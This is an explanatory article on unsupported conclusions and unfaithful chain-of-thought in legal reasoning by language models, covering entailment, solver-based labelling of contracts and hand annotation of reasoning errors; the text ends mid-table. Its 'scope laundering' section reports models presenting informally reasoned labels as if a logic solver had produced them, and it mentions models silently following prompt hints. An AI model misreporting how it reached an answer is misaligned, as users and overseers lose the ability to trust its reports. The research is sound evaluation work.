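# Unsupported conclusions in step-by-step legal reasoning by language models

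## When a legal conclusion does not follow from its premises

When language models answer questions about a statute, a contract or a case file, they usually write out some reasoning as well. Researchers call this a chain of thought, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes as step-by-step reasoning that a model generates before it answers. In a legal chain, most steps are premises, which state a rule, a fact or an intermediate finding. The last step is the conclusion, which should follow from the premises. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) divide chains this way in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* and look for errors in the premises and the conclusion separately.

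A model draws an unsupported conclusion when it quotes the rule and reports the facts accurately, but then concludes something that those statements contradict or are not enough to establish. Readers easily miss this error because the details they would normally look up (the quotation, the names, the dates) are all correct.

### Entailment, validity and soundness

In the strictest, logical sense, a conclusion follows from its premises when they entail it, meaning that it must be true if they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

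The encyclopedia's examples show that an argument's validity is separate from the truth of its statements. If all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid, although its premises and conclusion are false. In another example, the premises are that all popes live in the Vatican and that John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and the conclusion is that John Paul II is a pope. While he was pope, all three statements were true, but the argument is invalid because people who are not popes can also live in the Vatican. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore does not show that its conclusion is false.

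Ordinary arguments also leave premises unstated. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" depends on the premise that bachelors are unmarried, which some logicians treat as implicitly present. An unstated premise of this kind is a bridging assumption. Legal arguments depend on many of them, such as the assumption that a letter counts as writing, and a reader who allowed none would reject nearly every legal opinion.

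### How lawyers set out the steps

Law schools in the English-speaking world commonly teach students to structure legal reasoning as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *MASLegalBench* (2025) describes the issue as the legal question, the rule as the relevant law, and the application as the explanation of why each rule does or does not apply to the facts. The conclusion answers the question without adding any new rule or analysis, so anyone checking the reasoning should find all the support for the conclusion in the earlier steps.

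Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that IRAC has no letter for the facts. They use IRAC only to organise their discussion and warn that real legal argument is far more complicated. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares IRAC with the legal syllogism, in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. Legal theorists dispute whether judges reason strictly in this way. Judges also argue by analogy, weigh competing principles and read statutes in light of their purpose, and premises of these kinds can make a conclusion reasonable without entailing it. Requiring entailment is therefore fair when a rule sets a 30-day deadline, but much less so when it requires "reasonable" notice.

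German law has a close counterpart, which *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) divides into four steps, *Obersatz* (the legal norm under examination), *Definition* (what the norm's elements mean), *Subsumtion* (anchoring the facts under those elements) and *Ergebnis* (the result). *Subsumtion* can also mean the whole method, but in its narrow sense it means rule application, or matching the facts to each condition of a rule. Weitbrecht's guide for law students, *Grundstruktur einer effizienten Gutachtentechnik* (2022), presents the method as a syllogism in which the legal consequence follows necessarily if the facts satisfy the norm's conditions. He warns students against treating the definition as a separate step. He considers it another *Obersatz*, one level down, that the writer needs only where a term's meaning is not obvious.

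German law students write legal analysis in the *Gutachtenstil*, or opinion style, which puts the result last, while judges use the *Urteilsstil*, which puts it first. *Getting Legal Reason to Speak for Itself*, a study of the opinion style, explains that the writer starts with a hypothesis (A *could* be liable), tests every condition, and then affirms or rejects the hypothesis. Students are advised to use "therefore" rather than "because", so that reasons always come before results.

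A strict format does not guarantee a good inference, and Nagl and colleagues note that fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*. The study of the opinion style includes an example abridged from a student manual. A and B each put a lethal dose of poison into C's tea. The example defines an act as causing a death if the death would not have occurred without it, and concludes that A's act caused C's death. But B's dose would have killed C without A's, so on the definition's usual reading A's act did not cause the death. German criminal law handles such cases with a modified test for two causes that would each have been enough alone. The passage has the right format and reaches the right answer, but its conclusion does not follow unless that test is added to the premises.

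### An invented lease

The following case is invented. A tenant can end a lease only by written notice delivered at least 30 days before leaving. The tenant's letter reaches the landlord on 1 June, and the tenant leaves on 25 June. Was the notice valid? A model writes:

1. The lease requires written notice, delivered at least 30 days before the tenant leaves.
2. The landlord received the tenant's letter on 1 June.
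3. The tenant left on 25 June.
4. The notice was therefore valid.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct. But 1 June is only 24 days before 25 June, and the letter had to arrive by 26 May. The premises therefore contradict the conclusion that the notice was valid. Some further fact might make the notice valid, such as the landlord's agreement to accept short notice, but that fact would have to be in the file and among the premises.

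Suppose instead that nothing in the file shows when the letter arrived. The model states the rule and the leaving date, and again concludes that the notice was valid. The premises no longer contradict this conclusion, but they still don't support it, because it would be true if the letter arrived on 1 May and false if it arrived on 1 June. The model should have written that the file does not show whether the notice was valid.

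If we restore the date but the model misquotes the lease's notice period as 15 days, the conclusion that the notice was valid does follow, since 24 is more than 15. The argument is logically valid but unsound, because one of its premises is false. A reader has to compare the reasoning with the lease to find the error. In the original version, the model quoted the lease correctly, so checking the lease won't reveal the error and the reader has to count the days.

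### Two faults that researchers call "unfaithful"

Much of the research on chains of thought asks whether they are "faithful", a word with two meanings. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) calls a chain "unfaithful" when incorrect reasoning leads to a correct answer or correct reasoning leads to an incorrect one. The paper reports a manual check of 50 chains from each of six datasets, which found 7 and 17 such cases in two logical-reasoning sets. Most were correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. These are similar to unsupported conclusions but not quite the same, since a false premise can entail a true conclusion.

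*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses the other meaning, in which a chain is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the model's answer. The typical failure is post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when its answer is already fixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint at the answer into the prompt. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The term "unfaithful reasoning" is best kept for written chains that do not reflect what produced the answer.

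Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the lease file contains a note from the landlord's lawyer that the notice came too late. The model copies this conclusion, then writes a correct count of the days to support it. The conclusion follows from the steps, but the steps did not produce it. In another case, the model does derive its answer from the dates but applies "at least 30 days" as if it were "at most 30 days". It writes the rule correctly, counts 24 days and concludes that the notice is valid. Changing the delivery date in the chain to 1 May would change the model's answer to "invalid", so the steps did produce the conclusion even though they contradict it.

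Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use simple arithmetic to show that a correct chain of steps does not establish how a model reached its answer. They trained small models on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around at 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model could compute the final number from the middle step or directly from the original problem, and the written chain would be the same. To tell which it did, they replaced the 18 with a random number. If the replacement is 20, a model that uses the step will answer 1, while a model that skips it will still answer 96. Their strict definition of faithfulness requires the steps to be correct as well as used, so it excludes any chain with a bad inference.

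*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tells its graders that a chain of reasoning with an incorrect intermediate conclusion can still be faithful if it truthfully records the flawed reasoning the model actually used. But the same instructions list logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps as signs of unfaithfulness, so they still mix faithfulness with logical validity.

The ambiguity matters most when a study reports a single rate. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) count an output as faithful only if it passes two checks, one for influence and one for consistency. They planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, then checked whether it changed the reasoning or the answer. They also checked whether the model held one position throughout or explained any change, both with and without the planted argument. Across twelve models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of cases failed, compared with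 about 30% on legal questions. Most failures occurred when models changed position without explanation after the flawed argument was planted. Inconsistency was comparatively rare without it, so the 49.7% figure is not the rate at which ordinary answers clash with their own reasoning. The consistency check is also weaker than a test of entailment, because reasoning that ends "so the notice was valid", followed by the answer "valid", passes even if the dates show that the notice was invalid.

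### Right answers and supporting reasons

An answer can be right or wrong, and its reasoning may or may not support it, which gives four possible results. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers this way. The original facts of the lease example, on which the right answer is that the notice was invalid, can illustrate all four.

| | The steps support the answer | The steps do not support the answer |
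|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model counts 24 days, compares them with 30 and answers "invalid". | The model never mentions the delivery date and answers "invalid". |
| **Wrong answer** | The model misquotes the period as 15 days and answers "valid". | The model states the rule and both dates correctly and answers "valid". |

The table doesn't show whether the premises are true. A model that misquoted the period as 60 days would belong in the top left cell, because its answer is right and follows from the false rule it stated. Mishra and colleagues have a separate category for this kind of error.

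A test that marks only final answers gives full credit to the top right cell. This is a problem in law because people affected by a decision are entitled to see why it went against them. Linna and Linna count transparency among the basic requirements of judging. They add that every step must be open to justification and control, so that the parties (through the appeal courts) and the public can scrutinise the outcome. A tenant who learns only that the notice was "invalid" cannot tell whether to dispute the delivery date, the reading of the lease or the arithmetic.

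Nor can anyone work out the four cells from accuracy. If a model answers 78% of questions correctly, the top row adds up to 78% and the bottom row to 22%, and nothing in those totals fixes how either row divides. Ovalle and colleagues measured the division by removing the final answer from each chain and asking a grader, itself a language model, which answer the remaining steps supported. Their subject was general knowledge rather than law, in six languages. One model, Qwen3-32B, was almost equally accurate in Hindi (78.5%) and Korean (78.4%). Multiplying out the published rates gives these shares of all its answers:

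| | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Right, supported | 77.7% | 72.7% |
| Right, unsupported | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, supported | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Wrong, unsupported | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Correct answers without support were about seven times as common in Korean, a difference the accuracy scores don't show. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the grader worked from machine translations into English, which may have distorted some reasoning chains, and it matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of a sample of 24. It was also instructed to pick the answer that the steps most likely favoured, even if the support was weak, which is a far more lenient test than entailment.

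Wrong answers lacked support more often than right ones. In English, 3% to 13% of wrong answers were unsupported, compared with 0.6% to 2% of right ones, depending on the model. An unsupported conclusion is therefore some evidence that an answer is wrong, though the reasoning did support most wrong answers. Unfaithful reasoning seems to be even weaker evidence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of unfaithfulness and correctness across datasets and models. Han and colleagues, whose score combines both faults, found that it had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, too small to distinguish from zero.

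## Deciding what the supplied text supports

Whether a conclusion counts as unsupported depends on how much the grader assumes beyond what the text says. A strict grader accepts only conclusions that the text guarantees, while a lenient one also accepts those it makes likely. On real contracts, graders using these two standards often label the same conclusion differently, so a grader has to choose one standard before marking any reasoning.

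### The solver test

The strictest standard comes from logic solvers, which are programs such as Z3 that determine whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. Call the supplied text P (for premise) and the proposed conclusion H (for hypothesis). Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, use a solver's definition of support. P entails H if "P and not H" cannot be true, and P contradicts H if "P and H" cannot be true. Every other case is neutral. A grader therefore needs two checks, which have four possible outcomes:

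| Can "P and H" be true? | Can "P and not H" be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | P entails H |
| No | Yes | P contradicts H |
| Yes | Yes | Neutral |
| No | No | P contradicts itself |

The last row, for inconsistent premises, is easy to forget. If a contract sets two incompatible deadlines, its terms cannot all be true in any situation, so by the bare definition it both entails and contradicts every conclusion. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) therefore requires the premises to be satisfiable for the test to be meaningful, and Wang and colleagues discard any formal version of a clause that fails this check.

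The neutral label covers two different situations. The text may be unrelated to the hypothesis, as when the only evidence for a claim about keeping documents is a clause about disclosure to third parties. Or the text may address the right subject but not establish the conclusion. A grader looking for unsupported conclusions will mostly care about the second situation, because text on the right subject can look like support.

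A commercial product already runs the same test. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud service, lists "valid", "invalid", "satisfiable" and "impossible" among the possible results, and these four match the rows of the table. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding*, a "satisfiable" result can include one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. The two scenarios are more useful to a reader than the label alone. For the invented lease without a delivery date, they could be delivery on 1 May and delivery on 1 June.

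### What "only" does in the lease

In the invented lease example, the text contradicted the claim that the notice was valid, because the tenant could leave *only* by giving at least 30 days' written notice and gave just 24 days.

Without the word "only", the clause reads "A tenant can end the lease by written notice delivered at least 30 days before leaving." This guarantees that 30 days' notice works but leaves open whether 24 days' notice also works. The notice could be valid or invalid given the text and the dates, so the strict label is neutral. The word "only" makes 30 days' notice a necessary condition for ending the lease this way, while the shorter clause makes it merely a sufficient one.

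Most lawyers would still say that the notice was invalid. They would assume that the clause describes the only way for a tenant to leave, perhaps because a 30-day period has little point if a shorter one would do. Adding this bridging assumption to the premises restores the contradiction. The assumption is good in most leases, but it could be wrong in this one, for instance if another clause lets the tenant leave on shorter notice for a fee.

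Wang and colleagues treat the word the same way in their guidelines for annotators. An agreement that allows termination "only by the service provider" contradicts the claim that either party may terminate. If the agreement allows termination with 30 days' written notice, the claim that the company may terminate is neutral, because the clause doesn't identify who has the right.

A grader can keep several readings of an ambiguous clause instead of choosing one. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) proposes a bracket of such candidate readings. The method drops readings that demand more than the statement requires or guarantee less than it does, and keeps every reading the context doesn't exclude. For the shortened lease clause, both "30 days is enough" and "30 days is enough and nothing less will do" could stay in the bracket until something else in the file rules one out. The method still relies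 on judgement about what each reading implies, since most of its yes-or-no answers come from an entailment oracle rather than a formal derivation.

### What a neutral result counts as

Systems differ widely in how they score a neutral label, and some don't have one. *ATA* (2025) describes a program without a neutral label that decides whether terms and conditions cover a claim. If the solver cannot prove that a claimant is covered, the program concludes that they are not. This may suit settings where the claimant has to prove coverage, but it gives the same answer for someone the policy excludes and someone whose file lacks a date.

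*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, also groups contradicted assertions with ones the text doesn't address. Its contract questions use the labels "supported" and "unsupported", and the unsupported group mixes excerpts that contradict the assertion with excerpts picked at random from other topics. A model can do well on such a test by noticing that an excerpt is off topic, so a high score is little evidence that it can recognize an on-topic excerpt that falls just short of supporting the assertion.

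*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to claims that are possible but not entailed, whereas *ATA*'s rule gives them none. *VERGE* scores an entailed claim at 1.0, a possible one at 0.7 and a contradicted one at 0, and accepts an answer with an overall score of at least 0.75. An answer made up entirely of possible claims would therefore just miss the threshold, but a mixture of possible and entailed claims could pass. Because of such scoring differences, two systems can run the same solver test and report very different rates of support.

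### Relabelling ContractNLI

Wang and colleagues measured how much the strict test differs from an ordinary reading of contracts. They started from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset of 607 non-disclosure agreements. Koreeda and Manning wrote 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination of Agreement", and labelled each agreement as entailing, contradicting or not mentioning each one.

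Wang and colleagues applied the solver definitions by hand to a sample of these items. Of the items that changed, 71 moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Fewer went the other way, with 14 moving from neutral to entailment and 4 from neutral to contradiction. Another 2 switched between entailment and contradiction.

In one example of a typical change, a clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, even though the hypothesis reads like a paraphrase of the clause. If the parties agreed on the purpose by phone, the clause could be true and the hypothesis false.

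The paper gives three sizes for the dataset. Its text reports 400 relabelled examples, the totals in its label table (153 entailed, 52 contradicted, 295 neutral) add up to 500, and the final dataset has 610. The authors most likely relabelled 500 items and then added 110 new ones. The new items were all designed to be entailed or contradicted, so the count of neutral items would stay at 295. That is 48.4% of 610, which matches the paper's 48% score for always answering with the most common label. Out of 500, it would be 59%. The figure of 400 remains unexplained.

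If the sample did contain 500 items, reversing the changes gives original labels of 210 entailments, 66 contradictions and 224 neutral items. The 71 items are then about 14% of the sample but 34% of the original entailments. Each of those 71 "yes" labels needed something that the strict annotators could not find in the text.

The two annotators gave the same label 81.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627. Together, these figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on about 49% of items by chance, so they achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. A logician resolved their disagreements.

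The annotators disagreed on 19% of items, mostly over whether the label should be entailment or neutral. The relabelling changed about 22% of items (109 of 500), and most of those changes were also between entailment and neutral. A different pair of annotators might well have relabelled a somewhat different set, so the 71 is better read as a rough count of gaps than as a list of proven ones.

Some of the strict labels are debatable even given the definitions. In one example, the parties' duties cover all information that either side reveals, whatever the "way or form" of disclosure or recording. Wang and colleagues label as neutral the hypothesis that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information, because treating speech as a form of disclosure requires an assumption. But that assumption is hardly more than the meaning of the words, like the premise that bachelors are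 unmarried. Their example of a contradiction seems to need a larger assumption. The clause requires the recipient to return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of everything held electronically, and Wang and colleagues say this rules out keeping any confidential information. That follows only if all the information was tangible or electronic, but the recipient may also remember information heard in a meeting.

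The original labels encouraged a looser standard. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) gives a rule, learned from ContractNLI by an automated method, that a paraphrase of an express duty or definition still entails the hypothesis. One of its examples of equivalent wording is "oral or written form" for verbally conveyed information. That wording mentions speech, so even a strict annotator should accept it. But the rule also accepts "broader wording that clearly covers the same fact", which would presumably include the "way or form" clause.

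Part of the change may come from the amount of text rather than the standard. Koreeda and Manning labelled whole contracts. Wang and colleagues leave reasoning over whole documents to future work, and each example they print has a short passage as its premise. An assumption missing from one clause may be stated in another. Koreeda and Manning describe a contract that lets the recipient share information only with its "Representatives". That clause alone doesn't establish that the recipient may share information with outside advisers, but it does when combined with a definition elsewhere that includes professional advisers. Similarly, the clause about the purpose of disclosure would support its hypothesis if the agreement's first page stated the purpose. A grader who marks a conclusion as unsupported should either search the whole file first or say which part the label covers.

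### Pairs that isolate the missing assumption

For a subset of the relabelled items, Wang and colleagues wrote a second hypothesis that differs as little as possible from the first but that the text entails or contradicts. The two hypotheses form a minimal pair. A model that labels both as entailed has missed the difference that changes the correct label, while one that labels the first neutral and the second entailed has probably detected it.

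The paper describes the new hypothesis as one that supplies the missing assumption. For the shortened lease clause, that could mean changing "the notice was invalid" to "if written notice of at least 30 days is the only way to end the lease, the notice was invalid", which follows from the clause and the dates. But the paper's printed example replaces "verbally conveyed information" with "recorded information", which the clause in that example mentions directly. This avoids the doubtful step instead of stating it. Both designs test whether a model notices the gap, but only the conditional version states the assumption that would fill it.

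There are also more added items (110) than items that moved to neutral (89). If the reconstruction above is correct, the authors must have written several variants for some items or included items that had been neutral from the start.

### Four ways of labelling the same contracts

Wang and colleagues compared four methods on five models, using the strict labels as the answer key. With the plain prompt, the model received the annotators' guidelines and gave a label. With the structured prompt, it received instructions for translating the text into logic but still gave a label directly. In the third method, the model translated the clause and the hypothesis into formulas and then gave a label itself. In the fourth, Z3 computed the label from the formulas.

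| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 | Unusable Z3 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

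The paper's general conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy is too strong. Claude gained 20 points when it reasoned over formulas, but Qwen and Llama gained four points or fewer, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the plain prompt. The structured prompt lowered accuracy for every model. DeepSeek and Llama both scored lower with Z3 than the 48% they would have got by always answering "neutral".

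Broken code explains part of Z3's poor showing. When a model's code still failed after three rounds of repair, the authors marked it as invalid, and for most models the published numbers add up only if invalid items count as wrong. Leaving them out would raise DeepSeek's score with Z3 from 45.3% to about 59%, and Qwen's from 48.3% to about 57%. Both would still trail the same model's own labels, though the items with working code may also have been the easier ones. (Llama's results are less certain, because an appendix gives its error rate with Z3 as 63.2%, which doesn't fit an accuracy of 42.1%.)

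The kinds of error matter more here than the totals. The next table gives the two commonest confusions as a share of all items.

| Model | Neutral labelled as entailed: plain prompt | Same error: Z3 | Entailed labelled as neutral: plain prompt | Same error: Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
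| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

With a plain prompt, every model's most common error was finding support where the strict annotators found none. Claude did this on 20.3% of all items, or about 42% of the neutral ones, even though the prompt told it to rely only on the premise and not to add legal knowledge or common business practice. Using Z3 reduced this error for all five models but increased the opposite one, so each model then missed real entailments more often than it labelled neutral items as entailed. The paper describes false entailment as the dominant error across all models and methods, but its figures support this only for the two methods without formulas.

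Claude's Z3 figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. An accuracy of 74.5% means that 25.5% of items were wrong, but the six kinds of error listed in the paper add up to 12.0%, and there was no invalid code to explain the rest. If every unlisted error were a false entailment, the false entailment rate would be 17.4% instead of 3.9%, which is still a fall from 20.3%, but of 3 points rather than 16. If the breakdown is right and the accuracy is wrong, Z3 scored 88% and was Claude's best method.

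Z3 also cannot check whether an assumption belongs in the formulas. The models were told to state assumptions from the legal context explicitly, and they sometimes invented them. One clause required either party to return all materials on request within a number of days that the contract left blank. A model's translation of this clause added permissions, further duties to return material, and rules about obligations that survive the agreement, none of which the clause supports. A solver treats such additions as given, so a result of "entailed" means that the conclusion follows from the clause together with whatever the model added. Someone has to read the formulas to identify the additions.

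### Scope laundering

In the third method, Wang and colleagues prompted each model to reach its label by running the solver, Z3, on its formulas. They then ran Z3 themselves and compared the results. The model had often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" where Z3 returned neutral. They call this scope laundering, meaning that the model reasons informally and presents the label as if the solver had produced it.

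The paper describes the reported labels as "solver-consistent" in one passage but "solver-inconsistent" in the abstract, including the version in the *Know Your Limits* conference listing. "Solver-inconsistent" is correct, because the paper describes the cases it counts as those where the model's label differs from the solver's. "Solver-consistent" makes sense only if it means that the output looks as though it came from a solver.

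The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded, but the paper gives no adjusted figures for the other models, so Qwen may not have the highest rate after adjustment. The adjustment also doesn't match the table of invalid code. Removing the 15.6% of items for which Qwen's code never worked could lower its rate only to about 44%, so the adjustment must exclude a larger group, possibly including code that failed at first and worked after repair.

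Scope laundering is primarily unfaithful reasoning, because the model misreports how it got its answer, which may still be right. Qwen's own labels were correct for 69.1% of items and Z3's for 48.3%, so on at least a fifth of the sample the model was right when Z3 gave a wrong label or none. Some of the disagreements counted as laundering probably arose because the formulas left out something that the model took from the English text. But the claim of a formal check is false whether or not the answer is right. The practical remedy is to run the solver separately and keep its output, since a model's statement that it ran one is not evidence that it did.

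The result may not carry over to systems in which a proof has to pass a checker. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Between 87% and 99% of the proofs compiled. When a model wrote the formal statements and the proof together, the study found no evidence of systematic gaming, in which the statements misrepresent the problem so that a proof goes through. That is a different fault from the one discussed above, and the problems were logic exercises rather than contract clauses.

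### Background law and the strict standard

A standard that ignores statutes, precedents and rules of interpretation would mark many sound legal inferences as unsupported, and a model that learned to satisfy it would give poor legal advice. Lawyers are supposed to read contracts in light of these rules, and the parties usually write contracts expecting them to. Wang and colleagues themselves note that people understand contractual duties to exclude illegal acts, although few contracts include this exclusion.

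Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, accept much of this. They write that the relabelled items "are not errors" but conclusions that depend on assumptions a lawyer could reasonably make. In their view, legal interpretation and formal logic are different modes of reasoning, neither a sloppier version of the other, and a neutral label marks a conclusion as needing something from outside the text.

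That answers the objection to the labels but not to the scores, because the accuracy figures count a model as wrong when it makes the lawyer's inference. The published numbers limit how much this can matter. Claude's 20.3% with the plain prompt is about 124 of 610 items. The original annotators had also labelled at most 71 of those as entailed, so at least 53 were mistakes by either standard. The same subtraction leaves at least 114 such mistakes for Llama and at least 3 for DeepSeek, so nearly all of DeepSeek's false entailments could be readings that the original annotators shared. These figures depend on the reconstruction of the 610 items.

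The original labels also may not represent legal judgement. Wang and Gilpin attribute them to legally trained annotators. Koreeda and Manning, however, report that a computational linguistics researcher did the labelling with help from two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and that paralegals reviewed the wording of the hypotheses. The 71 changes therefore measure the difference between strict logic and a careful lay reading. Practising lawyers might have accepted more or fewer of the inferences.

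Both papers propose consulting a lawyer about neutral items. A program would compute the smallest set of assumptions that would turn a neutral result into an entailment or a contradiction, then ask the lawyer whether contract law or the context establishes them. If so, the assumptions are added to the premises and the conclusion stands. If not, the text does leave the matter open. For the shortened lease clause, the program would ask whether 30 days' written notice is the tenant's only way to end the lease. Answering that question is far quicker than checking the whole analysis, and it leaves a record of what the conclusion depends on.

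The proposal has some technical gaps. Wang and colleagues propose finding the assumptions with minimal correction subsets, a method taken from Singh and colleagues. In that system, such a subset is a smallest group of clauses to remove so that contradictory statements become consistent. A neutral result involves no contradiction, and the task is to find something to add, which logicians call abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, includes tests in which a model must list every individual fact that would make an unprovable statement provable.

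Those tests allow several answers, and the smallest may be useless. Adding the conclusion itself always works, since "the notice was invalid" follows from the assumption that the notice was invalid. A usable tool would have to restrict the candidates, for example to general rules of contract law, and discard any that contradict the text, since a contradiction would make every conclusion follow. A single short assumption, such as "24 days is reasonable notice", can be the parties' entire dispute. This is a problem for Wang and Gilpin's suggestion that a few simple assumptions signal an easy case.

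Neither paper reports a trial with lawyers, so nobody yet knows how often lawyers would agree on the answers. The disagreement between the study's own annotators suggests that lawyers would sometimes disagree too. A grader can still use the idea without any software by writing the missing assumption next to each neutral label. Two graders who disagree about the lease can then argue about whether its notice clause is exclusive, a legal question with an answer, rather than whether the conclusion "follows".

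## Labelling the steps and the conclusion by hand

After settling what counts as support, a grader marks where a written chain of reasoning goes wrong. Mishra and colleagues published a detailed procedure for doing this by hand, with their guidelines, counts and several annotated chains. Their labels work well for finding faulty premises but less well for identifying unsupported conclusions, because several categories mix these with other faults.

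### The questions and the chains

The questions come from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a US textbook that teaches law students through multiple-choice problems. Civil procedure is the law of how lawsuits run, such as which court can hear a case and how a defendant must be notified. *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure* (Bongard, Held and Habernal, 2022) presents a dataset made from the book with its author's permission. Each of the 918 entries contains an introduction to the relevant law, a question, one candidate answer, and Glannon's analysis of why that answer is right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues used the same material as 175 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

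The introduction supplies the rules, precedents and exceptions, so a model doesn't have to remember any law. A wrong answer usually means that it misread or misapplied the introduction. The questions are still hard. Glannon wrote them for university students, and Bongard and colleagues note that he put the harder ones at the end of each chapter.

For the hand labelling, Mishra and colleagues took 30 of the questions and collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and from two smaller, open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The resulting 120 chains contained 537 premises in total and one conclusion each. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and have been replaced by far stronger ones, so the error counts are out of date, but the procedure would work on a chain from any model.

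### The order of the work

An annotator starts with a worked example, then separates the conclusion, which picks an option, from the premises before it. The annotator labels the premises first, giving each one as many labels as apply, and then labels the conclusion. Annotators can use Glannon's analysis to check their labels at any point, and the guidelines encourage them to try the legal question themselves.

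There are three kinds of premise error:

- A misinterpretation misreads or leaves out part of the law, the question or the options. This is a broad category that also includes applying a rule incorrectly or incompletely.
- An irrelevant premise does not help to answer the question, even if it is true.
- A factual hallucination conflicts with the facts of the scenario or has no basis in them.

One chain contains two of these errors. In the question, a California company sues Pollux, who is also from California, in state court, and Pollux tries to move the case to federal court. The model described both sides as companies, which the annotators marked as a factual hallucination. It then reasoned that the case could not move because the company had brought it in state court, which is a misinterpretation because the procedure exists for cases that start there. The actual obstacle was that the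 company's claim rested on state law. Anyone can catch the first error by rereading the question, but Mishra and colleagues say that detecting a misinterpretation requires the expert answer.

For the conclusion, the annotator chooses from five error labels or records no error:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion from false premises | The answer is wrong and at least one premise has an error. |
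| Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | The answer is wrong and the premises have no errors but don't fully support the reasoning. |
| Right conclusion from false premises | The answer is right but at least one premise has an error. |
| Right conclusion from incomplete premises | The answer is right but the premises, though correct, are not enough to justify it. |
| Right conclusion with hallucinated content | The model picks the right option but misstates what it says. |

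The Pollux chain chose the right option, so it belongs in the third row.

The order of labelling affects the results because, under the guidelines, annotators choose the conclusion's label according to whether the premises contain errors. A single premise with an error therefore puts the chain under "false premises", even if the conclusion doesn't depend on that premise. Irrelevant premises count as errors too, even if they are true.

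For example, one question asks for the minimum amount at stake in a diversity case, which is a federal lawsuit between citizens of different states. The amount must exceed $75,000, so the correct option is $75,000.01, but the model chose $75,000. The annotators faulted only one premise, a true but irrelevant remark that the Constitution sets no minimum. They noted that the model had misunderstood "exceeds" when it drew its conclusion. The chain was still recorded as a wrong conclusion from false premises.

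### Marla's domicile

The paper's main example concerns domicile, which determines a person's state citizenship for diversity cases. A person's domicile is the most recent state where they have lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without planning to leave at a definite time or after a definite event. They keep that domicile until they both live in a new state and intend to remain there indefinitely. Glannon gives the example of Acari, who leaves Hawaii for a one-year acting job in California and plans to move to New York afterwards. Acari remains domiciled in Hawaii, even if he swears never to go back.

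Marla grew up in Montana and moves to Denver, Colorado, for a two-year hairdressing course. She isn't sure she wants to be a hairdresser. If she likes the course, she will finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly Montana. If she doesn't, she will drop out and look for a job, preferably in Denver. She rents an apartment on a six-month lease. The right answer is that she is domiciled in Colorado, because she lives there and has no definite plan to leave.

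One model answered Montana. Its steps, in paraphrase, received these labels:

| Step | Annotators' label |
|---|---|
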